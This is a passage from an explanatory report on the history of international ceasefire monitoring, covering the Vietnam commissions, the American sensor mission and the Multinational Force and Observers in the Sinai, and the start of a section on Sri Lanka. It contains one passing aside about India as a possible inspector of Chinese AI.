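On 2 June 1962, Canada and India concluded that North Vietnam had violated the ceasefire. According to a British diplomatic note in Hansard (1962), the record of the UK Parliament, they found it proven "beyond reasonable doubt" that the North had sent armed and unarmed personnel, weapons and supplies into the South for attacks on its army and government. The commission also found that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting increased American military aid, and had in effect formed a military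 alliance with the United States.

Poland dissented, and India wrote a rebuttal. According to an editorial note by the U.S. State Department, the published report included letters to the liaison offices in Saigon and Hanoi protesting their lack of cooperation when the commission tried to inspect for war material.

Because the commission in Vietnam had a neutral chair, Poland could not stop India and Canada from attributing violations to its ally, North Vietnam. In Korea, the Polish and Czechoslovak members had been able to block any report on the fighter planes at Uiju.

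But the report went to the co-chairs of the Geneva Conference, Britain and the Soviet Union, who had no third member to break a tie. Britain endorsed the report, treated American aid as a response to northern attacks, and asked the Soviet government to join it in an appeal. In a reply that Hansard also printed, the Soviet government supported only the parts that all three members had accepted and backed the Polish dissent on the rest. It also complained that Britain had ignored the finding about an American alliance. The two governments took no joint action, and the insurgency grew.

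Britain had also suggested that the commission consider stationing mobile teams on Vietnam's borders. Eight years earlier, the ceasefire had given the teams the right to work there. India's vote could break a tie inside the commission, but it could not get inspectors into places the parties kept closed or make anyone act on the inspectors' findings.

### How the members voted

Canadian diplomats had trouble remembering any Polish vote against North Vietnam. They believed Moscow decided Poland's position and accused the Poles of delaying investigations in the North while pursuing every complaint against the South. These recollections come from the opposing delegation, but Poland's 1962 dissent is consistent with them.

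Canada did vote against South Vietnam, although it favoured the American aim of keeping the South independent, but it was not impartial in every respect. Some Canadian staff passed information about conditions in the North to the United States, though the information was of doubtful value because their movements were tightly restricted. Time describes a Canadian member of the Cambodia commission examining a grenade after a helicopter attack on a border village. The fragments were clearly from American-made rockets, and the grenade was a type that American helicopters fired. He asked to record that he found it "unusually rusty", apparently to cast doubt on it as evidence.

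According to Brosnan, India voted with Poland more often than with Canada in Vietnam, but sided with Canada on important decisions that affected the South's security. Thakur (1980), in *Peacekeeping and foreign policy*, tabulated the decisions that the commission published up to February 1965 and listed several ways such counts could be distorted. For example, if a party refused many investigations at once, the commission might record only one decision against it, so the totals could understate how much it had obstructed.

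Whether a violation was open or secret also affected the record. In August 1965, the senior official in Canada's foreign ministry complained that over the past year the commission had taken "decision after decision" against the South Vietnamese and the Americans but had been slow to act on northern interference. He admitted that the facts in most of these cases were clear and that Canada, in all honesty, had to support the decisions. University of Toronto Libraries' *Repurposing the Commission* reprints a section of the Canadian government study in which his memorandum appears. The Americans delivered aircraft and advisers openly, while the North moved its men in secret. Even a fair commission would probably have found more violations by the side that was easier to observe.

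### India's interests

India's vote could decide the result, so both sides had a reason to lobby for it. In February 1962, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Indian ambassador that he wanted the commission to deal with violations from the North. The next day, American officials gave the ambassador a paper asking the commission to act on the South's complaints before accusing the South of anything, or at least to accuse both sides at the same time. The commission's June report accused both sides. There was good evidence against each, so the report does not show that India gave in to the Americans.

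The Canadians thought India, as chair, often compromised when the facts called for a tougher line on the North. Kelly attributes this partly to India's regional interests. The Indian government disliked the French and American presence in Asia and seems to have expected that the Viet Minh would one day rule all of Vietnam.

Gadkar-Wilcox uses the papers of Nehru and of an Indian adviser on the commission to explain why India nevertheless turned against Hanoi by the early 1960s. Nehru had staked his reputation as a leader of non-aligned states on keeping Laos neutral. When North Vietnam sent troops there, Indian officials stopped trusting it and became less willing to support its complaints against the South.

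Thakur and other historians put more weight on India's quarrel with China, North Vietnam's ally. Relations between India and China had been deteriorating since India gave the Dalai Lama asylum in 1959, and this may have contributed to India's vote. The war between the two countries cannot explain the vote, because it began in the autumn of 1962, some months after the special report. India's relations with China would also matter if anyone proposed India as an inspector of Chinese AI.

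After the war, India wanted good relations with the Soviet Union, North Vietnam's other main supporter, which gave it a new reason to avoid offending Hanoi. In 1963 Canadian and Indian members of the commission completed a legal report on subversion by the North, but India refused to release it over the next two years. In February 1965, India and Poland submitted a majority report on the American bombing of the North, and Canada attached a minority statement. India's position in the commission had changed twice in about five years, although it had stayed outside both alliances the whole time.

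The commission withdrew all its teams from the North that same month. Canada considered leaving in the summer but decided to stay, partly because membership helped it resist American pressure for a military contribution. Its military contingent in Vietnam peaked at 82 in 1955. By 1970 it was down to about 20, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*.

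### The commission of 1973 and Canada's exit

The Paris agreement of January 1973, which allowed the United States to withdraw its troops from Vietnam, created a new International Commission of Control and Supervision. India was not a member. It had angered South Vietnam by opening full ambassadorial relations with Hanoi while keeping only a consulate in Saigon. The members were Canada and Indonesia, which Edwin Moise of Clemson University describes as anti-communist, and Hungary and Poland, which he describes as communist. The negotiators had returned to the even split of the Korean commission, and the new body had to act unanimously.

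Canada had foreseen the problem and, before joining, told the Americans and others that any new commission should have full freedom of movement and report to a permanent political body responsible for the ceasefire. Kelly writes that North Vietnam opposed an effective commission, and that the United States would not insist on one because it wanted an agreement that let its troops leave. Canada joined anyway because it feared endangering the peace and its relations with Washington, but it promised to serve for only sixty days before reconsidering.

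The Polish and Hungarian members did everything they could to prevent investigations of the North. The unanimity rule kept the commission from criticising this, so the Canadian commissioner, Michel Gauvin, complained in public, a practice known as the "open mouth policy". In February, Canada failed to persuade a conference in Paris to create the political body that Canada had asked for. Its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, then visited Vietnam and found that neither Vietnamese side was respecting the ceasefire. At the end of March, Canada agreed to serve another sixty days, and it left on 31 July.

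The time limit made it easier for Canada to leave than it had been for Sweden and Switzerland in Korea, but it gave Canada little influence over the inspections. The other governments wanted Canada to stay, but North Vietnam gained nothing from a stronger commission, and the United States needed Canada less once American prisoners and combat troops were out of Vietnam. Iran replaced Canada, and the war continued until North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975.

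## The Sinai, 1975 to 1982: American civilians and sensors between two armies

In May 1967, President Nasser of Egypt ordered a UN peacekeeping force out of the Sinai and Gaza. The UN had sent the force after the Suez war of 1956, and it could stay only as long as Egypt agreed. Egypt then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. In June Israel attacked and captured the whole peninsula. In *Sensors in the Sinai*, a study from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Vannoni (1998) writes that the expulsion accelerated the slide into war and that the Israelis surely remembered it when they negotiated over monitors in the 1970s.

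Egypt attacked the Israeli forces in the Sinai in October 1973, and the fighting left the two armies entangled on both sides of the Suez Canal. Under a first agreement in January 1974, a new UN force patrolled a narrow strip between them. A second agreement, usually called Sinai II, was signed in September 1975. It moved the Israelis further back and put American civilians, organised as the Sinai Field Mission (SFM), in a wider buffer zone.

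### The bargain over the passes

The Giddi and Mitla passes cut through a high ridge about 30 kilometres east of the canal. They were the main routes across the Sinai for large mechanised forces, whose supply trucks needed roads or firm ground. Israel also had an electronic listening station at the western end of the Giddi Pass.

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted Israel to withdraw from the passes and from the oil fields on the Gulf of Suez, which supplied about half of Israel's oil. In return, Israel wanted Egypt to formally renounce the state of war. Sadat refused because he could not risk appearing to abandon the other Arab states. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, failed to resolve the disagreement in March 1975. That month the Israeli defence minister, Shimon Peres, said that Israel needed twelve hours' warning of an attack and that the proposed withdrawal would leave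 it with six.

In June Sadat told President Gerald Ford that he would not let Israel keep the Giddi station but might accept an American presence there. Peres then pressed for American civilians to run warning posts in the buffer zone. Under the final terms, Israel left the passes but kept its station, and the United States paid $13 million for an Egyptian station facing the Israeli lines, so that each side could watch the other. The Americans would watch the passes and check both stations.

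### A monitor that armed one side

The United States was not neutral, since it supplied Israel with weapons. Sadat accepted American monitors partly because his relations with the Soviet Union had broken down. He could not easily fight another war without Soviet arms, but with American support he might recover the Sinai anyway and concentrate on Egypt's economy. Israel also needed American support. The night before Egypt and Israel initialled the agreement, American and Israeli negotiators worked until morning to settle military relations, assurances about Israel's oil supply, and what would happen if the Soviet Union intervened in the region. Either government would have risked a great deal by deceiving the Americans. The Americans also had a reason to report fairly, because a biased report could have ended their new relationship with Egypt.

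The UN force already in the Sinai could have watched the passes, but Israel and Egypt trusted only the United States to run the warning system. According to Vannoni, that was the finding of Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which also found that Israel lacked confidence in some of the UN force's members. Owen Roberts, deputy director of the American mission, describes some of the UN's difficulties in ADST's *Sinai Reader*, a collection of interviews with American diplomats. When an aircraft crossed the zone, the five national units in the UN force often disagreed about its type, its route or whether they had seen it at all. The UN commander could not choose one unit's report without offending the others, so he might take two or three days to comment, although military jets could reach either capital from the Sinai in minutes.

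Roberts was comparing the UN with his own organisation. The UN commander, General Ensio Siilasvuo of Finland, was equally unimpressed by the Americans. In his memoirs, which Vannoni quotes, he called their equipment old-fashioned and said they added very little security. Vannoni thinks Israel mainly wanted to avoid depending on a single outsider.

The terms of the American role also dealt with the danger Israel had seen in 1967, that one country could dismiss the monitors on its own. Neither Egypt nor Israel had the right to do so, but the United States had to accept a request to leave if both made it. Otherwise, it could withdraw its staff only if they were in danger or no longer necessary.

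Congress approved the mission reluctantly in October 1975. North Vietnam had captured Saigon that spring, and members were wary of anything that might draw American troops into another war. They required a report every six months and barred serving military and intelligence personnel from operating the system. The ban on intelligence officers probably also reassured Egypt, which had reason to fear that American observers would spy for Israel.

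The American proposal that formed part of the 1975 agreement set the limit of 200 Americans, all civilians. William Kontos, who directed the mission from Washington, told ADST that he and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had chosen a staff limit "rather arbitrarily" for a congressional committee. But the figure of 200 was already in the agreement when Vance took office in 1977.

The State Department hired E-Systems, a Texas electronics company, to install and run the equipment. It had the warning system operating 28 days after construction began. GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977) counted 165 American volunteers at the mission and judged that they had been adequately checked for links to intelligence agencies. Most worked for E-Systems, and about two dozen were government employees, who dealt with the Egyptians and Israelis.

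### From an alarm to a report

The mission monitored 620 square kilometres with three watch stations and four fields of sensors, one at each end of each pass. If an army truck entered the eastern end of the Mitla Pass at night without permission, seismic sensors beside the road would pick up the vibration. They could detect a vehicle from up to 500 metres away and a person from up to 50. The mission set them in rows of three at right angles to the road, so a heavy truck would set off sensors further out than a car would. This gave the operators a rough idea of a vehicle's weight.

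Some seismic sensors had a microphone that switched on for 15 seconds after three triggers within 20 seconds. The mission also used magnetic detectors, which reacted to moving metal, and cables under the roads, which reacted to a vehicle's weight. On a few tracks it had pairs of infrared beams, and the order in which a vehicle broke them showed its direction.

When the sensors detected movement, they sent a radio signal to the watch station, where a chart recorder plotted it. Two operators on a 24-hour shift estimated the number, size, speed and direction of the vehicles, then looked for them through a night-vision device. They could see a large vehicle from 20 kilometres away by day and 5 kilometres at night. Sensors alone were not enough, because about 6,000 permitted vehicles entered the sensor fields each month and operators could not tell a permitted truck from a forbidden one by its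 seismic signal.

If the truck has no permission, the operators radio the duty officer at the base camp and confirm the message by teletype, a machine that prints text as it arrives. The officer, a State Department diplomat, signs a report. Camp staff send it simultaneously to the Israeli government in Jerusalem, the Egyptian defence ministry in Cairo, two UN headquarters and the American missions in both countries. The report can arrive within five minutes.

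Sending the same text to both governments at once gave each less reason to suspect the Americans of favouring the other, but the camp's separate, secure link to the State Department still left some room for suspicion. The sensors were easy for both parties to understand because they were unclassified and transmitted without encryption, and several types had been used in Vietnam. Vannoni argues that Egypt and Israel would have found a more advanced system harder to accept because they might have suspected that it was being used to collect intelligence. But the sensors could not show whether anyone had tampered with them, so they suited parties that were unlikely to interfere.

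The sensor field at the western end of the Giddi Pass was less well covered than the others. The base camp was meant to double as its watch station, and surveyors had marked the planned site with rocks. The builders could not find the rocks and put the camp somewhere with no view of the western entrance, so patrols had to drive out to investigate alarms there until the mission installed a television camera in 1977.

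### What the two sides could see for themselves

The Americans covered a small part of the buffer zone, while a UN force of about 4,200 soldiers controlled access to all of it. Every two weeks, UN soldiers also inspected the strips on either side, where each army could keep no more than 8,000 men, 75 tanks and 72 artillery pieces. Either party could request an extra inspection within 24 hours. According to the CIA's *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, the UN force, not the Americans, was responsible for enforcing the rules.

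American reconnaissance planes photographed the area every seven to ten days, and Washington gave the results to Egypt, Israel and the UN. This improved on the 1974 arrangement, which let the UN force see the pictures only when one party complained of a violation. But American experts still interpreted the photographs and chose what to share.

Egypt and Israel could each watch for signs that the other was preparing to attack, without relying on the Americans. Each could fly reconnaissance planes up to the middle of the buffer zone, and each had its own listening station on the ridge. Roberts thought that warning of an attack was too vital for any country to leave to a third party, and he described the mission as a referee that reported breaches of the rules. The agreement did give the Americans a part in short-range warning by requiring them to report any armed force moving into the passes.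 If they missed an Egyptian armoured division, Israel still had a good chance of spotting it.

Either side could have used its station to cheat, because each had up to 250 people inside the buffer zone with rifles and machine guns. UN troops escorted staff and supplies to the perimeter, and American officers at the gates checked people, vehicles and weapons around the clock. The officers rotated between the Egyptian and Israeli gates. One of them, Russell Sveda, recalled that they rarely knew their postings more than a day or two ahead, so neither side could time a delivery for a lenient inspector.

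About once a month, American inspectors searched an entire station for forbidden weapons, but they were not allowed to assess what the listening equipment could do. This was a form of managed access. Members of the mission believed that, as a further precaution, Israel had removed its most sensitive equipment before the agreement came into force.

### The bazooka at the Israeli station

One morning, according to Roberts, the American officer at the Israeli gate noticed a bazooka in the back of a truck delivering food to the guards. When he pointed it out, the driver drove off. The Israeli colonel in charge of the station then produced a length of tubing with a handle and said it was a training dummy. But the American was a former Marine who had served in Vietnam, and he had seen the weapon from just over a metre away. The mission reported a violation to all parties.

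The colonel still refused to hand over a real bazooka, so the Americans closed the station. The agreement allowed them to limit the number of people inside but did not explicitly allow them to stop all movement. It was a Friday, when about a hundred Israelis normally went home for the Sabbath and another hundred replaced them. The Americans persuaded a UN checkpoint to hold up the relief convoy. An Israeli major threatened to overrun the mission's headquarters and sent heavy vehicles as far as the checkpoint. At dusk, after calls to the Israeli defence ministry, the colonel handed over the bazooka.

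The Americans in the Sinai had deliberately not asked Washington for instructions. They expected officials there to worry about other business with Israel and about the lack of legal authority. Their independence mattered because a monitor that needs something else from a party may be slow to accuse it. But the mission succeeded partly because Israel's leaders wanted to preserve the agreement, and a government that cared less could have sent the convoy through.

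The story comes from one participant, speaking about fifteen years later. Roberts also said he later learned that the bazooka was there because Israel had stored some illegal weapons at the station before the Americans arrived, in case the agreement failed. The mission had found several forbidden weapons in its first inspection and made the Israelis remove them. If Roberts was right, inspectors with access to the whole station had still missed others.

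### Settling disputes and calming fears

Disputes went to a Joint Commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives, which met in the buffer zone under a UN chairman about once a month, or within 24 hours if either side asked. The chairman could not impose a decision, so the parties had to agree on a remedy. Unlike the inspection teams in Korea, the Americans could determine and report what had happened without anyone else's consent, which left the parties to argue only about what to do next.

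The mission also stopped some disputes by identifying false alarms. Early on, the Egyptians mistook Israeli small-arms practice for the start of fighting, and the Israelis made the same mistake when the Egyptians were blasting rock for a building site. Each time, the Americans prevented a reaction by quickly explaining the noise.

A more dangerous mistake came about a year into the mission, when an Israeli major telephoned at nine in the evening to say that three Egyptian helicopters were in the buffer zone. His side would shoot them down, he said, unless the Americans removed them. None of the mission's sensors had gone off, although a helicopter's rotors would have set off many. Staff at a watch station could see red lights near the Suez Canal, about 50 kilometres to the west. The major would not believe this, so the Americans asked the staff of the Israeli listening station to tell Tel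 Aviv what they could see. They had been watching the same lights for some time, and their report settled the matter. Perhaps only fellow Israelis could have convinced the major's superiors that quickly.

### Ninety violations in four years

The mission watched the passes from 22 February 1976 to 25 January 1980 and cost $92.7 million in total. About $21 million of this went to building the permanent facilities. Running costs were lower by the later years, with a budget of $11.7 million for fiscal year 1979.

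The sensors went off about 200 times a day on average, which would come to more than 280,000 alarms over the whole period. Almost all came from permitted traffic or natural causes, including gazelles, camels, fog and low-flying aircraft. Rodents chewed through the connections because they liked the salt from the operators' hands, until the operators started wearing gloves. The mission reported 90 violations to the Joint Commission, all minor, so the visual checks spared the two governments a great many false reports.

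The mission attributed 67 of the 90 violations to Israel and 2 to Egypt, and could not identify who was responsible for the other 21. Nineteen of those 21 involved aircraft, which were much harder to follow than vehicles. In *Fifth Message to Congress Transmitting a Report on U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, President Jimmy Carter reported 22 violations over six months, all of them unauthorised flights. Officers tracked planes by comparing compass bearings taken at different posts. Wayne White, who served with the mission in 1978 and 1979, recalled in an interview with ADST that one colleague had scratched the points of the compass into a concrete step to avoid having to use a real compass.

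As in Vietnam, the figures partly reflected what the monitors could see, so they are not a fair comparison of how well the two sides behaved. The eastern sensor fields were very close to the Israeli lines, while the western ones were well away from the Egyptian lines, and at first nobody had marked the boundaries clearly. An Israeli patrol could therefore cross by mistake much more easily than an Egyptian one.

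Some Israeli violations were deliberate. Several Americans recalled Israeli soldiers testing whether the mission would notice them, and White described tracks showing that an Israeli patrol had entered the buffer zone during a storm. Sveda told an Israeli general that the mission had found 80 Israeli violations and only two Egyptian ones. The general replied that Israel was too small to take the monitoring on trust, and that the Americans had missed a lot. The staff's totals vary. Roberts remembered 71 Israeli violations by the time he left, more than Vannoni's figure for the whole period.

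Whatever the exact number, the Americans reported far more violations by Israel, which their government armed, than by Egypt. This is good evidence that they were willing to report against a friendly country, though the violations were small and reporting them did Israel little harm. The mission never had to report that Israel was preparing an attack, which would have been a much harder test.

### How much the sensors mattered

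GAO's auditors visited in the spring of 1977 and concluded that the mission's surveillance and reporting were "of secondary importance to the actual American presence in the area", according to Vannoni. The US Department of Defense had advised from the start that fewer people could run the sensors remotely, but American officials kept the larger staff because they wanted a visible sign of commitment to the peace process. Siilasvuo had doubts about the equipment but agreed that the Americans' presence strongly discouraged an attack from either side. An army advancing through the passes would have had to drive past American civilians and answer to the US government for it.

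The technical task was also unusually easy. The passes were narrow, few people lived nearby, and the dry, sandy ground carried vibrations so well that the seismic sensors worked beyond their normal range. The main danger was a column of tanks and supply trucks, which is hard to hide. Smaller targets caused more trouble. Bedouin herders hid so well that operators often could not confirm an alarm, and smugglers led camels loaded with hashish through the buffer zone.

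Vannoni credits UN and American monitoring with a major contribution to the peace treaty that Egypt and Israel signed in March 1979. He worked at a centre that promoted this kind of monitoring, and other causes are hard to rule out from his study. Sadat had gone to Jerusalem in November 1977 to address the Israeli parliament, and both governments wanted good relations with the United States. Monitoring probably made the Israeli withdrawal of 1975 politically possible and kept small incidents from damaging the talks that followed. Neither side tried to launch a surprise attack, so it is unknown how much warning the system would have given.

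### Counting troops after the peace treaty

Under the 1979 treaty, Israel would leave the rest of the Sinai in stages by April 1982, and both countries would limit their forces near the border. The treaty gave the monitoring to the UN, but the UN force left because the Soviet Union blocked an extension of its mandate in the Security Council in July 1979. Israel had worried instead that Egypt would order the force out. Egypt and Israel asked the Americans to take over.

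In September 1979 the United States agreed to check troops and weapons in two large zones of the Sinai and at four Israeli technical sites, according to a 1981 GAO report. The mission shut down its sensors in the passes in January 1980. Its main job had been to detect forces entering an area where none were allowed, but now it had to visit areas where forces were allowed and check whether they exceeded the limits. In the zone nearest the canal, for example, Egypt could have up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks.

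The mission did this with four teams, each with two American civilians and a liaison officer from the country under inspection. They visited every two months and counted soldiers and equipment by hand, spending two days in the zone nearest the canal and one day in each of the next two. In the two days before a visit, observers with hand-held cameras flew low over the area in light aircraft, which helped them spot equipment that the ground teams might not be shown.

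The teams reported 29 minor violations during the Israeli withdrawal, which ended in April 1982. The Multinational Force and Observers, a permanent organisation independent of the UN, then took over the inspections.

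## The Sinai since 1982: a permanent force owned by the two parties

Egypt and Israel created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in 1981 because the United Nations could not provide the force that their peace treaty called for. The Soviet Union had threatened to veto a UN force, according to *40 Years On, the Sinai Multinational Force Still Plays a Vital Role* (2021), a Jerusalem Strategic Tribune article by Thomas Goldberger, the MFO's representative in Israel. On the day the two countries signed the treaty in March 1979, President Carter had sent their leaders identical letters promising that the United States would arrange an alternative multinational force if the UN did not provide one.

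In May 1981 the president of the Security Council announced that the Council's members could not agree. That August, Egypt and Israel signed a protocol setting up the MFO. It replaced the Sinai Field Mission on 25 April 1982, the day Egypt resumed sovereignty over the Sinai.

### A charter between two governments

The MFO is an independent international organisation with headquarters in Rome. Under its protocol, reprinted in the UK Government's *Exchanges of Notes concerning the Establishment of a Multinational Force and Observers* (1982), Egypt and Israel jointly appoint a Director-General for four years and can replace him early. He appoints, with their approval, a military commander who must be of a different nationality from his own. The first Director-General, Leamon Hunt, was a retired American diplomat, and so were several of his successors. The early commanders came from Norway, New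 Zealand, the Netherlands and Australia.

Egypt and Israel must also agree on every country that sends troops, so neither can bring in an ally that the other distrusts. Contributing countries can leave if they give adequate notice. Australia withdrew its helicopter unit in 1986, Canada sent a replacement, and Australia returned in 1993 to replace a departing British contingent. The Korean armistice had no procedure for such changes.

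Under the protocol, Egypt and Israel split any costs that others do not cover. In practice, the United States, Egypt and Israel each pay a third of what remains after smaller donations from countries such as Japan and Germany. The MFO's own history, published in 1999, argues that sharing the cost gives all three governments an active interest in the force's work. Egypt and Israel also have leverage over the inspectors, because both must approve the budget each year.

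Neither country can order the force to leave on its own, the way Egypt ordered out the UN force in 1967. The treaty had required the Security Council, including all five permanent members, to approve the removal of UN personnel. Under the protocol, removing the force instead follows the treaty's procedure for changing its security arrangements. Either party can demand a review, which must begin within three months, but any change needs the consent of both, according to an agreed minute reprinted in Nyrop's *Israel, A Country Study* (1979).

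### Soldiers and observers

Only a small part of the MFO checks whether the armies are within the treaty's limits. In 1999, this was the job of a Civilian Observer Unit of fifteen people, all American, about half of them on loan from the US State Department. Battalions from Colombia, Fiji and the United States ran checkpoints and observation posts on the Egyptian side of the border, and Italian vessels patrolled the Strait of Tiran.

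The soldiers came from many countries, but the inspectors were all American. Members of the earlier American mission transferred to the new inspection unit in 1982, so Egypt and Israel kept inspectors they already knew. The unit seems to have grown since 1999, because UNDOF (2017), the UN force in the Golan Heights, reported a visit by 23 of the unit's members.

*Avoiding an Epic Mistake* (Orion and Thompson, 2020) reports that the military force shrank from about 2,700 soldiers in the early 1980s to 1,156 in 2020, drawn from thirteen countries and including 454 Americans. The observers carried out their thousandth verification mission in February 2024, according to the MFO's *News & Media* page.

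### One inspection

The treaty divides the area into four zones. Zone A, nearest the Suez Canal, may hold one Egyptian mechanised division. Zone B, in the centre of the Sinai, may hold four battalions of border guards with up to 4,000 people. In Zone C, next to the border, Egypt may have only civil police with light weapons. In Zone D, on the Israeli side, Israel may have up to four infantry battalions with a total of 4,000 soldiers.

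MFO observers carry out verifications at least twice a month. If Israel suspected that Egypt had secretly moved six tanks into a police camp in Zone C, it could request an extra verification, which must take place within 48 hours. Before a regular mission, observers fly over the area to prepare. The MFO has to clear these flights with the Egyptian authorities, so Egypt knows an inspection is coming.

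The team then travels with an Egyptian army liaison officer for two to four days by road and helicopter. At the camp, the observers count the tanks, for which the limit is zero. Egypt might have driven the tanks away before the team arrived, but a new bunker or runway would be much harder to hide.

The force commander refers the possible breach to the Director-General, who decides whether it is a violation. Once the MFO confirms a violation, the commander must report it to both governments at the same time, within 24 hours. Egypt then has 48 hours to remove the tanks and tell the MFO it has done so. MFO members may not tell outsiders what the team saw without the Director-General's authorisation, even after they leave the organisation.

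Egypt and Israel have no vote on whether the MFO finds a violation, but the MFO cannot force either country to correct one. Egyptian and Israeli liaison officers discuss disputes at least once a month and can decide only by agreement. According to the MFO's history, the party at fault usually corrected a violation immediately and otherwise did so after talks. The history does not include the number of violations, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

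### Changing the limits by consent

The treaty's limits were meant to prevent a war between Egypt and Israel. Later, the main danger in the Sinai came from armed groups, and Egypt wanted soldiers in places where the treaty allowed only police. INSS's *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation* (2016), by the Israeli researcher Assaf Orion, describes the two governments' response, the Agreed Activities Mechanism. They agree in advance that the MFO will not treat a particular deployment as a violation. If Israel has consented to six tanks in Zone C, for example, the observers would report a violation only if they found a seventh. The original limit stays in the treaty, and the exception is supposed to be temporary.

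In 2005, as Israel prepared to leave Gaza, the two governments agreed that Egypt could replace a police battalion at Rafah, on the Gaza border, with a battalion of border guards. The MFO took on monitoring them. Some people wanted it to monitor smuggling tunnels as well, but Egypt, Israel and the MFO's leaders decided against this. Orion thinks they were right, because this kept the force to its original task. In November 2021, a joint military committee allowed Egypt to station more border guards at Rafah and strengthen their capabilities. Ahram Online's *Egypt-Israel* calls this the first amendment to the treaty.

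An insurgency in the Sinai after 2011 put much more strain on the limits. In August 2012, jihadists killed sixteen Egyptian border guards and used their armoured vehicle to break through the border into Israel. Egypt then sent troops into northern Sinai without coordinating with Israel, which caused serious tension. David Satterfield, the MFO's Director-General, travelled between the two governments, carried messages and devised procedures for the new deployments. Orion and Thompson credit him with helping to contain the crisis, but they were arguing for keeping American troops in the MFO, so they had a reason to emphasise its successes.

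By February 2018, Egypt's army chief of staff was claiming to have 88 battalions fighting terrorism across Zones A to C. According to Orion and Thompson, the treaty allows 30 army battalions in Zone A and four border guard battalions in Zone B. They write that Israel willingly agreed to larger deployments, partly because the MFO could check what Egypt had sent. But they warn that the repeated exceptions were gradually remilitarising the Sinai.

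The insurgency also made it harder for the MFO to watch the border. After attacks on its bases and personnel, it left ten outposts in 2016 and moved its main headquarters in the Sinai from the north to the far south. By 2020 it had six manned sites and six checkpoints with cameras, down from 44 remote sites in 1982, although it had closed many of those sites earlier to save money.

### Keeping the Americans in the Sinai

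The US Department of Defense has considered withdrawing American troops from the MFO several times since the 1990s. In 2020 it argued that Egypt and Israel no longer needed an intermediary, that other countries could replace the Americans, and that the soldiers would be more useful elsewhere. Orion and Thompson answer that no other acceptable country could replace the eight American helicopters, and that the remaining contributors would soon leave if the Americans did.

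Egypt and Israel have consistently opposed an American withdrawal. Because both governments help pay for the MFO, their opposition is better evidence that they value it than praise from the MFO's own officials. But they may value the American commitment more than the inspections, as GAO's auditors had suggested about the sensor mission.

### The complaints of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 Israel began complaining openly about Egyptian deployments. Its ambassador to the United States, Yechiel Leiter, told American Jewish leaders that Egypt was in "very serious violation" of the treaty, according to Jewish Insider's *Alleged violations of Israel-Egypt peace treaty ring alarm bells in Israel* (2025). The article cites an estimate that Egypt had camps for 180 battalions in the Sinai, against a limit of 47. That limit is higher than the one Orion and Thompson give, perhaps because it includes later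 agreements.

An Israeli official told Jewish Insider that Egypt could ask permission to exceed the limit and that the two countries were still coordinating, but he would not say whether Egypt was deploying troops first and telling Israel afterwards. Sources in JNS's *Cairo ups Sinai military presence in violation of peace treaty* said that Israel always approved violations retroactively, once Egypt had made them routine, though one admitted that the situation was "better than it was in the past".

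In September 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave US Secretary of State Marco Rubio a list of alleged violations and asked Washington to pressure Egypt. Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. to press Egypt on military build up in Sinai* (2025) quotes Israeli officials who said that Egypt was building military infrastructure, some of it suitable for an attack, where the treaty allowed only light weapons. *Israel Asks U.S. to Press Egypt Over Alleged Sinai Military Build-Up*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, says the alleged construction included longer runways that fighter jets could use and underground sites that could store missiles. The Israelis had no evidence that Egypt was storing missiles there. They also complained of fewer observer flights, which would have made the claims harder to check.

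An Egyptian official rejected the allegations and said that the Trump administration had not recently raised the matter with Cairo. Egypt says its troops are fighting extremists, according to DW's *Making sense of Egypt's alleged military buildup near Israel* (2025). The Israeli newspaper Maariv, relayed in Arabic by Lebanon24's *تهديدٌ استراتيجيّ... إنتشار الجيش المصريّ في سيناء يُثير قلق إسرائيل*, accepted that this had once been a good reason. It asked why the reinforcements remained after Egypt had greatly reduced the extremists' activity. Fighting extremists would also not easily explain missile storage, if that is why Egypt built the sites.

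Israel may have broken the treaty too. Jewish Insider notes that its occupation of the Philadelphi Corridor, the strip along Gaza's border with Egypt, could be a violation. In August 2026, Addiyar's *منشآت إسرائيلية جديدة قرب الحدود المصرية تثير جدلاً* (2026) reported a controversy over new Israeli installations near the Egyptian border. An Israeli website described them as defensive technology. The treaty allows early-warning systems in Zone D, so whether the installations are legal depends on what Israel built and where.

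The quarrel has not stopped Egypt from sending personnel to a multinational force in Gaza. In June 2026 the US State Department published photographs of Egyptian soldiers joining the International Stabilization Force there, according to Egypt Independent's *Photos* (2026). American officials presented Egypt's border with Gaza as an advantage. The MFO has drawn its troops from further away, and none of its contributors in 2020 bordered Egypt or Israel. A neighbour may know the area better and care more about the result, but it also has more of its own interests to protect.

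### What a confidential monitor can do

The MFO's reports might settle many of the factual questions about the Sinai, but only Egypt and Israel are entitled to receive them. The MFO used to publish an annual report, but Orion writes that it stopped in 2015 after the reports "were used for political ends". The Director-General can authorise disclosures, but he is unlikely to do so against either government's wishes, since the two of them can replace him. Israel can therefore accuse Egypt, and Egypt can deny the accusation, with little risk that the MFO will publicly contradict them.

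Confidentiality also makes it easier for the two governments to cooperate. Israel is very unpopular in Egypt, and an Egyptian government can withdraw a few tanks more easily if the public does not know that Israel complained. Israel can also agree to Egyptian reinforcements without a public argument at home. Orion contrasts this with UN forces in the region, whose reports to the Security Council have given the parties material to use against each other.

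In the current dispute, publishing the number of Egyptian tanks would not be enough to show whether Egypt had broken the rules, because that also depends on what Israel has approved and when. If Israel approves a deployment a month after it begins, a violation becomes permitted although nothing has changed on the ground. The MFO can give both governments an accurate count and call a meeting within 48 hours, but it cannot make Egypt ask first or make Israel refuse. Israel took its list to Washington because the United States, as the treaty's guarantor, had more influence over Egypt.

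## Sri Lanka and Aceh, 2002 to 2008: when nationality decided who could stay

Sri Lanka's government and the Tamil Tigers signed a ceasefire in February 2002, after more than a decade of fighting had reached a stalemate. The Tigers, formally the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, wanted a separate state for the island's Tamil minority. Norway brokered the agreement and then led the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission (SLMM), whose staff came from Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland. In 2006 the Tigers forced out three of the five countries at once, and only Norway and Iceland carried on. Egypt and Israel, by contrast, had a procedure for replacing a country that left their force in the Sinai.

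### A mediator that also led the monitors

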